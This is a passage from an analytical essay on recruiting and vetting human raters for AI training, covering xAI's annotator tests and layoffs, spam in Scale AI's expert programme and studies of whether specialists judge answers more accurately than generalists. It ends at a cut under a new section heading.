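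An entrance test is closer to the actual work, provided it tests the right thing. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of language models as judges, recruited raters on Prolific. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree, approval from earlier clients on at least 99 percent of their work, and a score above 80 percent on ten examples built from the study's guidelines. Twenty-one people qualified and earned $15 an hour. The test was meant to find people who understood the guidelines and followed them carefully. That is a sensible aim, but someone could pass without knowing anything about medicine or law.

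Ten questions are also very few. If they carry equal marks, a score above 80 percent means at least nine right answers. An applicant who would typically get 95 percent of such questions right has a 91 percent chance of passing, compared with 38 percent for one who would get 80 percent right and 15 percent for one who would get 70 percent right. If a programme allows three attempts with fresh questions, the last applicant's chance of passing at least once rises to 38 percent. A longer test separates applicants better, but someone who knows the subject has to write it and replace the questions once applicants start sharing them.

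### Hidden items and track records

Once raters are working, a programme can mix in test items with known answers. Raters can't tell which items these are, so the results show how they perform in their ordinary work, not just in an exam. This is probably the most direct check on competence, but it uses up a lot of paid work. If one item in 20 is a hidden test, a rater who completes 500 items has answered 25 tests. If 20 of those answers were right, the rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 96 percent. Narrowing that range to about four points either way takes around 400 hidden tests, or 8,000 items in all.

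Those 8,000 items give only an overall figure. To learn that the physicist is good on stars and poor on drug doses, the programme needs enough hidden items in each subject, answered by somebody who knows it. She may never rate that many drug questions. Programmes also tend to pick hidden items with clear answers, which are easier than the cases where they most need an expert.

Secrecy is another weak point. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, the company that recruited most of the HelpSteer3 raters, left at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard in public view. The company could expose answer keys in the same way.

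Checking a rater's track record takes almost no effort because the data already exist. *Trust or Escalate*, for example, uses a 99 percent approval rule. A high approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted the rater's work, but a client who can't judge an answer may well accept a confidently stated mistake.

Programmes can also judge raters by their record of agreement with colleagues. In *RAVEL*, two people scored each piece of writing, and the five annotators who had agreed most with the others then rechecked all the labels due for release. Selecting raters this way excludes careless ones, but it can also exclude the best one. If four raters misread the p-value and a fifth gets it right, the fifth has the worst record. More careful methods of estimating reliability from the labels also have to deal with the possibility that most raters share a mistake.

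### xAI's overnight tests

In September 2025, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, used tests to sort people who already worked there. Its data annotation team had more than 1,500 people in its main Slack channel. Some were specialists, and others were generalists who moved between projects such as video, audio, long-form writing and Grok's personality. Early that month, several senior employees lost their Slack access, and managers asked workers in one-on-one meetings to explain what they did.

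On the night of Thursday 11 September, Diego Pasini, the team's new leader, told staff to stop some of their work and complete tests by Friday morning. According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*, the subjects included STEM, coding, finance, medicine, safety, and audio and video annotation, along with Grok's "personality and model behaviour" and "shitposters and doomscrollers". Some tests ran on CodeSignal, a platform for assessing skills, and others on Google Forms. More than 200 workers acknowledged the message with a green tick, and over 100 replied with questions or concerns.

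Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* describes some of the tests. In the one for shitposters, workers had to rank posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger", identify spam, share their favourite memes and send a screenshot of their own activity on the site. Former workers said they also had to rate sexually explicit or violent images in that test, including one of a woman being sexually assaulted. In an audio test, workers had to tell an AI voice from a human one in two clips. If they only had to pick the artificial clip, anyone guessing would have had a 50% chance of being right.

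A test like this may be more useful than a degree for choosing people to judge memes, since there is no degree in the subject. However, the screenshot showed how much someone used X, and the deadline favoured people who were free that night. Two workers stayed up all night to finish, and another ran out of time.

xAI dismissed at least 500 people that Friday evening, telling them that it was cutting most of its generalist tutors. It promised to pay US workers until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first, and locked people out of its systems almost immediately. Since the tests had been due that same morning, there was very little time to mark them. xAI did not answer Business Insider's request for comment, so nobody outside the company knows how much the scores counted.

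As the layoffs began, xAI announced on X that it would "immediately surge" its specialist team tenfold. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) quotes the post, which invited applications in STEM, finance, medicine, safety and "many more" fields. When Reuters asked about the layoffs, xAI referred it to this post, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

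At xAI, a "specialist" was someone assigned to one kind of work, whether or not it related to a profession. The 16 open roles included one for "Memes and Headline Commentary", and advertised pay rose from $35–$65 an hour to $45–$100. At a meeting on 15 September, Pasini promised 10 percent raises and said the layoffs were over. A few hours later, xAI let go more than 100 more people, many of them apparently on international contracts through agencies. The remaining tutors were to join specialist teams the next day.

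### What became of the tenfold increase

In the first months of 2026, xAI recruited accountants, scientists, finance experts and comedians. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 June that it had paused this hiring. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that xAI's recruiters were struggling to process all the candidates. If they were right, the company had plenty of applicants but could not screen and hire them fast enough, a plausible result of announcing a tenfold increase before building a way to vet people.

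The pause covered fields such as finance, law and STEM, but xAI kept looking for people with language skills. *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported a new role at $35 to $45 an hour on 8 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service, was announced as Pasini's replacement in an internal note the same day. The report describes a team that includes "hundreds of experts".

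xAI never said how many specialists it was multiplying by ten. Pasini, however, told staff that the whole annotation team would grow tenfold, and it had about 900 people left after the second round of cuts. That would make roughly 9,000. "Hundreds of experts" may leave out some of the team, but it is hard to reconcile with anything near that number.

By late summer the company, now part of SpaceX, was hiring again. On 8 August, xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026) advertised for an Igbo speaker at the same rate as the Chinese role. Five days later the company posted xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026), a salaried job running data projects and working with the tutoring teams. Specialist hiring had resumed in at least one field by 4 September, when xAI sought humanities tutors in another advert titled *AI Tutor* (2026). The job pays $35 to $75 an hour and calls for deep knowledge of at least one of nine fields,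 from linguistics to the performing arts. A PhD is preferred but not required. Applicants must also habitually rely on primary sources and be able to make the best case for views they oppose, both of which would be hard for xAI to confirm from a CV.

### Bulba Experts

Scale AI's client, Google, had already decided what qualifications it wanted. Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to provide authorities in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, meaning gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT.

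A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients would require certain degrees but that "there were no verification checks". Another former contributor said that many people lacked the advanced degrees the work called for. The manager also recalled that the department that assigned contributors dumped "800 spammers" into one team, where they spammed every task. Many got paid anyway, and some whom Scale AI caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

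Scale AI seems to have responded with blunter filters. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This would have excluded qualified Kenyans, for example, without screening out unqualified people from other countries. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which tries to detect machine-written text. That doesn't test whether contributors know the subject, since they can write wrong answers without using a machine.

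A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents show "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This may be true, and the published accounts do not establish how much bad work reached Google. But removing spam only checks finished work, and the statement doesn't address whether Scale AI verified the degrees that clients asked for. A wrong answer from an unqualified but diligent contributor is much harder to filter out than gibberish.

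Casilli's blog post *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, citing an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, alleges that Scale AI recruited thousands of highly qualified tutors and left them idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. The post gives little detail, and Casilli is a harsh critic who compares the company to a Ponzi scheme. If the allegation is right, a client could have checked every tutor's degree and still not known who rated its items.

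### Verified accounts for sale

Even a company that checks every applicant may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy and sell accounts on rating platforms, particularly Scale AI's Outlier. Outlier pays according to the contributor's country, so an account from Europe or North America is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. The seller needs a resident's identity document and phone number. The buyer connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the right country and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN.

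One reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan number began opening an Outlier account with his phone number, and the reporter stopped when the platform asked for photo ID. Another seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded another $30 and another $50, and never handed it over. So part of this market is fraud against buyers. But when a reporter advertised for people to work on an existing account for 40 percent of its earnings, experienced workers replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him half.

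Some sold their services by subject, including a man called Mugo, who offered a team for "Maths, physics, chemistry and Gen ai accounts". If such an account passed a credential check, Outlier learned about the account's owner but nothing about Mugo's team. An entrance test has the same weakness, because the owner can take it before renting the account out. So does a track record, because it stays with the account when someone else uses it. Hidden items work better because they test whoever is working that day.

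Someone working on another person's account is not necessarily less skilled than the owner. A man in Nairobi who worked on an Italian account said his expertise was in mathematical problem-solving, and he may have been better at it than the owner. The client can't find out from a credential check which of them was better.

Nobody knows how common this is. The sellers' figures, such as ten new accounts a day, are advertising, and the reporters never obtained a working account. Outlier did not say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. It said every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. These measures seem to catch some people. Mugo complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why.

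## Do specialists judge answers more accurately than generalists?

Specialists judge answers more accurately than generalists when the right answer depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire and is hard to find quickly with a web search. On very hard science questions, they lead by about 30 percentage points. The gap shrinks when written instructions specify exactly what to look for, and careful generalists can then come within a few points. Specialists also contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, so a single specialist's judgment is often an unreliable standard.

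To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need something to compare their verdicts with. A multiple-choice question has a known answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. For most other items, researchers treat the verdict of a panel of professionals as correct. This favours specialists, because a generalist who spots something the panel missed is marked wrong. These comparisons therefore measure how closely generalists agree with professionals, which is not quite the same as how often generalists are right.

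### Hard science questions

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (2023) to have answers that are known but hard to look up. People with or working towards a PhD wrote four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same subject answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled non-experts, who could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. If people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the four options, the experts knew just over half the answers and the non-experts about one in eight.

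The non-experts in GPQA were experts in other subjects, so a biologist might get a chemistry question. GPQA is therefore also good evidence that a specialist's advantage can disappear just outside their field.

The gap between experts and non-experts is probably smaller on ordinary items than on the questions Rein and colleagues collected, because they paid question writers bonuses when experts got a question right and non-experts got it wrong. Raters also usually see a worked answer, and they can sometimes spot a bad argument even if they couldn't have solved the problem themselves.

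Models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39 percent in 2023. The best models now score above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. A specialist rating these models on such questions will sometimes be less reliable than the model.

### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well laypeople notice medical mistakes. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer questions from the public. Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 reply was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Replies with a "no" or more than two "maybes" generally counted as low-accuracy, and these made up 44 percent of the total.

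In the main experiment, 96 online participants each rated ten replies without knowing who had written them. The replies came from a pool of 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 replies and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 replies.

| Reply | Rated valid | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
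| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Laypeople accepted 87 percent of the replies that the physicians had faulted. They rated the high-accuracy replies only eight points higher for validity, a small gap given that the physicians had separated the two groups completely. They rated the low-accuracy replies about the same as doctors' replies, with no statistically significant differences.

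In one example from the paper, a user asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor says no, explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and describes treating it with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replies in one sentence that surgery may help but is not guaranteed to. A lay reader could not tell from that reply that a doctor had ruled out the operation.

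The physicians' verdicts are less reliable than they appear in the table, partly because the physicians knew that GPT-3 had written the replies. Three of them later rated the doctors' replies too, again knowing the source, and scored GPT-3's lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and showed no significant preference for either. Some replies may therefore have been placed in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew a machine had written them. The group could also include replies that no physician had called wrong, since three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough.

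The participants also gave their impressions while imagining themselves as the patient. A paid rater who looks up the drug or the operation might do better. The experiment is good evidence that lay people's trust in an answer is a poor guide to whether it contains medical errors, but it doesn't measure how much more accurate a physician would be as a rater.

Later research doesn't always fill this gap, because the two groups often answer different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers from newer models. The physicians scored medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness and ease of understanding. This design can show whether laypeople trust the accurate answers, but not how many errors they would have found if asked to look.

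### Legal answers

Laypeople also favor machine-written legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK residents advice from lawyers and from a language model on traffic, planning and property cases. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment with 78 people gave the same result. In a third, 110 people told the two kinds of advice apart better than chance.

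In one case, a neighbour seems about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer's advice cites section 57 of the planning act, the general requirement for planning permission. The model's advice cites section 196 and says it prohibits such demolition in conservation areas, but the case as printed doesn't mention a conservation area. To a lay reader, the two citations look equally authoritative. No lawyers rated the advice, and being willing to act on it is not the same as judging it accurate, so the experiments don't measure how much more accurately specialists would judge it.

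Legal training also helps people see which facts matter. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates studied a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. The law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts considered essential to the dispute, compared with 68.1 percent for the others, although their requests were only slightly longer. The experiment tested writing rather than rating, but a rater who doesn't realise that a fact is important is unlikely to notice when an answer ignores it.

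*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) shows more precisely what experts add, with a model in the role of the non-specialist. Language models took a written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and both the examining committee and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the results. The two gave similar marks for style and language. GPT-4o gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the logic, and it missed many of the weaknesses the committee found, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gap is out of date.

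None of this shows that an individual lawyer is reliable. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to judge answers to 30 realistic tasks from large commercial firms, such as drafting an indemnification clause or summarising a court order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, and the researchers varied the prompt to produce three levels of quality. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience confirmed that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

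When the attorneys compared two answers, they chose the one intended to be better 67 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Combining their choices helped a great deal, giving an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the 1,530 comparisons were evenly spread, each pair of answers was compared 17 times. A majority of 17 people who are each right 67 percent of the time, and who err independently, would be right more than 90 percent of the time.

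The attorneys did far worse when they scored answers against rubrics written by legal experts. Their scores favored the intended winner only 54 percent of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long. This complicates the case for rubrics. NVIDIA's professionals agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer met a given criterion, but people can agree on every criterion and still produce totals that miss what makes one answer better. Alternatively, the prompts may have changed qualities that the rubrics were right to ignore. The attorney study included no generalists, so its 67 percent figure shows how hard the items are but not how much legal training improves accuracy.

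### Translation

Translation allows a cleaner comparison. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same texts on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. Each group rated ten German versions of English news and ten English versions of Chinese news, most of them translated by machines and the rest by people.

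The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. For Chinese to English, however, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. For English to German, they agreed with the professionals on the top two, both human, but ranked a third human translation fifth, behind two machine translations. Its translators had deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

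How much this matters depends on the language pair. The rank correlation between the two groups' average scores is 0.94 for English to German but 0.33 for Chinese to English. For the seven systems translating into German, the groups disagreed only about the order of second and third place, so a company choosing between those systems would have gained almost nothing by hiring professionals. Similarly, specialists' labels did not change the ranking of MultiPref's six models.

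The professionals were much harsher, however. They gave the worst German version 3.32, while the crowdworkers gave it 4.85, so the crowdworkers were probably missing mistakes. The crowdworkers' German scores all fell within half a point, while the professionals' spanned almost two points. Chance can change the ranking when gaps are that small, and the crowdworkers' averages were also noisier because each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones.

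### Stories, and whether anyone read them

Writing also has professional standards, although they are looser. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues reported in 2021 that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, couldn't tell human stories from those of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, while English teachers clearly preferred the human stories. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, repeated the teachers' half of the experiment with three certified teachers and 400 stories. On a five-point scale, the human stories scored 0.2 points higher for grammar and 1.1 points higher for how well the sentences fitted together. GPT-2 could write correct sentences, so teachers had to read the whole story to notice most of its faults.

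Crowdworkers may not have read the stories carefully. In *STORIUM* (2020), another project on machine-written stories, submission times showed that most workers had not read the context, although all had approval ratings of 99 percent. Karpinska and colleagues also found that crowdworkers did better when they saw a human text next to a machine one. Neither problem has much to do with teaching qualifications. Comparing a professional with a hurried, badly paid crowdworker measures attention as well as expertise, and this also applies to the translation results.

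### Careful people without the specialism

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, come closer to separating the two. Their coders used written rules to decide whether political texts fitted a category such as fiscal policy or climate security. The coders included ordinary crowdworkers and five specialists who had PhDs and had worked on the topic, two for one category and three for the other. The three authors, who are political science PhD students but not experts in these topics, also coded the texts.

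The researchers chose half the texts because 13 language models agreed about them and the other half because the models disagreed. The table shows how often two people gave the same label.

| Who is compared | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| A specialist and a PhD student | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A specialist and a crowdworker | 68.3% | 65.8% |
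| Two crowdworkers | 60.4% | 65.6% |

On the clearer texts, specialists agreed with PhD students almost as often as with each other, but they agreed with crowdworkers 25 percentage points less often. On the divisive texts, specialists agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. The crowdworkers seem to do slightly better there, but each category had only ten such texts, so the difference could easily be chance.

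The students were not typical generalists, since they had some training in the discipline and, as authors, good reason to concentrate. Even so, a careful reader with good rules seems able to replace a specialist on this kind of item. The rules matter a lot. When the researchers clarified the definition of one difficult category, agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

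Rules work less well when raters have to judge whether a claim is true. Instructions can define fiscal policy, but they can't contain everything a pharmacist knows about drug interactions. Code is in between, because a generalist can run a program and see that it returns the wrong total without understanding the algorithm, but is unlikely to notice a security hole that none of the tests cover.

### How often physicians disagree

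Medicine has the most detailed figures on disagreement between specialists. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

The physicians agreed less than that figure suggests, because they said yes 77 percent of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35 percent of cases. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. OpenAI's figures for agreement between physicians range from 55 to 75 percent, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

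Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians are explain very little of this disagreement. Only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts came from differences between physicians, and 15.8 percent came from differences between criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to the individual case. Their model has no separate term for the answer being judged, so that share includes the ordinary difference between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, as well as disagreement. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 points.

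Missing information made a bigger difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4 percent of cases where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. So a company that wants more consistent verdicts may gain more from supplying the patient's age and medication than from hiring more eminent doctors. But these categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with clearer, more complete conversations.

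Physicians can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient. They agreed with a kappa of 0.94. A panel of language models agreed with them just as closely, which suggests that the task required little medical knowledge.

Other professions show a similar range. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 between professional translators for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, even with a detailed scheme for marking errors. In Freitag and colleagues' data, the strictest translator working from Chinese recorded nearly 80 percent more error points per segment than the most lenient one. But low agreement among specialists doesn't mean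 generalists would do as well. For emotional support, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement of 0.40 to 0.80 between experts and 0.08 to 0.27 between laypeople, on slightly different measures.

### The same expert, three months later

Specialists also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts from language technology and the IT industry scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness, then scored some of them again about three months later. In the second round, 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, 37.5 percent rose by one point and 25 percent fell by one.

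No score moved by more than a point, so the experts had not reversed themselves. The sample may also have been as small as eight scores, since Lin and colleagues don't report how many they compared and all three percentages are multiples of 12.5 percent. Firmer evidence comes from a study, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. They repeated their earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category between benign and cancerous, only 53 percent of the time.

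Lin and colleagues also had the experts write down their criteria, then tried to make a small Llama model imitate each expert's scores. Giving the model an expert's criteria as well as their background made its imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts may have been judging by things they could not put into words, or they may have rationalised their scores afterwards. A model this small may also be bad at using the extra text. Agreeing on whether a business idea is innovative is much harder than agreeing on whether a report contains a specific point, even for people with finance degrees.

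It is less clear how narrow a specialism has to be. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed as often on cases within their own specialty as on other cases. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and the most common specialty made up only 42 percent of a physician's cases on average. They acknowledge that this test could miss a real effect. Family and internal medicine also account for about two-fifths of the conversations, and most doctors can handle those. A cardiologist can probably judge an answer about a sore throat about as well as a family doctor can, but a family doctor may be worse at judging one about heart valves.

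## When experts and ordinary users disagree, whose judgment should count?

It depends on what raters are judging. If a question has a right answer, the people most likely to know it should decide, and on difficult subjects those are usually specialists. If the question is whether readers enjoy a story, their own reactions are the answer, and a professor of literature can only predict them. No profession has the expertise to settle whether a chatbot should take sides in politics. Many programmes nevertheless ask raters for one overall preference, which mixes these different kinds of question.

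### Two groups of readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, show how much expert and ordinary readers can disagree. They asked 28 writers from leading US master of fine arts (MFA) programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author. Readers compared a human passage with a machine passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific.

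The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the machine passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so 1 means no preference and anything below 1 favours the human passage. Since choosing one passage means rejecting the other, this ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the machine passage. If readers choose the machine passage 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 for the machine passage and 1/3 for the human one, and the odds ratio is 9.

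| Readers | How the model was prepared | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: machine chosen | Style: odds ratio | Style: machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Prompting only | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General | Prompting only | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| MFA | Trained on the author's books | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Trained on the author's books | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

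The percentages for trained models come from the paper, and those for prompting are approximate conversions from the odds ratios. Under prompting, the MFA readers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the machine one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold. It is still a strong preference, whereas the general readers leaned toward the machine text on quality.

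The result changed when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups then preferred the machine's writing, general readers by a wider margin. One reason is that the models that were only prompted wrote in clichés. MFA readers tended to reject passages that an AI detector scored as machine-like, while general readers did not. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the effect among MFA readers. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about specific faults that MFA readers noticed and fine-tuning removed.

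*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the 28 experts with 131 lay judges, using the majority verdict on each pair. With prompting alone, the experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7 percent of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0 percent, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning cut the gap to 6.7 points. With only 90 pairs, however, the true gap could plausibly be anything up to about 20 points, so this result doesn't show that the groups had come to agree. In the larger study, individual expert and lay choices still differed by 12 points after fine-tuning. Both papers also appear to use the same expert judgments, so the second is not an independent replication.

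The judges' written reasons help explain the difference. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, imagery and syntax. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The complaint is mistaken as a judgment of likeness to Wallace, but the judge can't be wrong about what they enjoyed reading.

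Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat such differences as matters of taste. They modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories, using features such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in mood. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group cared about readability and rich language, while the mostly expert group cared more about themes and emotional development. However, each collection had only one kind of reader, so differences between the stories may explain some of the apparent split. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports a similar split for very short Spanish fiction and recommends using both groups.

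### Emotional support

Comfort is partly a matter of taste too, but a comforting reply can do harm. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They compared these ratings with crowdworkers' on 21 measures, such as whether the supporter validated the person's emotions or gave unwanted advice.

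Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. They agreed only weakly with the experts, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.58 between experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of the values it lists.) In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more.

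However, crowdworkers sometimes agreed more closely than experts with the people who had asked for help. On nine of the measures, those people had rated how the reply made them feel, such as whether they felt understood or cared for. Crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers and the people who asked for help may both have been generous, which would make their scores look alike. But raters were asked whether the reply would make this person feel understood, and on that question the person's own answer should carry more weight than a theory of good listening.

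A reply can make users feel understood without helping them. *What Users Cannot See* distinguishes between replies that soothe users, offer them another way of seeing the situation, or endorse their view of what happened and who was to blame. A single reply can do more than one of these. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default manner, as a friend, and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role also led the model to endorse users' views more and offer fewer new perspectives, and the therapist role had the opposite effect.

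Lay raters found the two roles about equally helpful, rating the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even when asked to look for endorsement, they identified by majority vote only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. A developer could therefore learn very little from a helpfulness score about which kind of reply the model was giving.

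It's less clear that lay raters are especially bad at spotting endorsement. They caught 60 percent of it and 67 percent of the attempts to offer a new perspective, not a large difference with so few cases. The two trained annotators also agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since some users really have been treated badly. The researchers did not measure whether the friend's replies left anyone worse off.

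### Three accounts of what a rater is for

These studies show that the groups differ, but not whose labels a company should use. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the choice depends on why the company is asking raters, and describes three possible reasons.

In the first account, extension, the designers know how they want the model to behave but can't judge every item, so raters do it for them. A rater is right if the designers would have given the same verdict, and the designers can overrule a rater who is wrong. OpenAI said it was aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to its own researchers' preferences, and it selected raters partly for agreeing with those researchers. A company with this aim should hire people who learn its guidelines quickly and apply them consistently. They can be generalists, and a degree matters only if it helps them predict what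 the designers would say. GlobalLogic's super raters, with their degrees in writing and teaching, fit this account better than either of the others.

Raters can also provide evidence about something the designers don't know. If the unknown is a matter of fact, the company should hire people with the relevant knowledge, usually specialists. If it is what the public likes or finds offensive, the company needs a representative sample, as in an opinion poll, and specialist knowledge is irrelevant. The company could also hire people who are unusually good at predicting public opinion.

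The third possibility is that raters have authority, meaning that the company has a reason to follow their verdict because of who they are, even if it thinks they are mistaken, much as with a legislature's vote. Coyne argues that raters could have this authority if they were a random or representative group and the company had agreed to accept their decisions. Neither specialists nor ordinary generalists qualify. A generalist who answered a job advert does not represent other people, and a company that can discard raters' labels has not agreed to be bound by them.

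A company can't treat raters as both authorities and extensions of its designers. If it asks the public to decide what counts as harmful and then removes raters who disagree with its staff, it is no longer consulting the public. Coyne also warns that a company could present its model's behaviour as the public's choice while making the important decisions itself, and so seem less responsible for any harm than it is.

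### A drug dose, a short story and a political question

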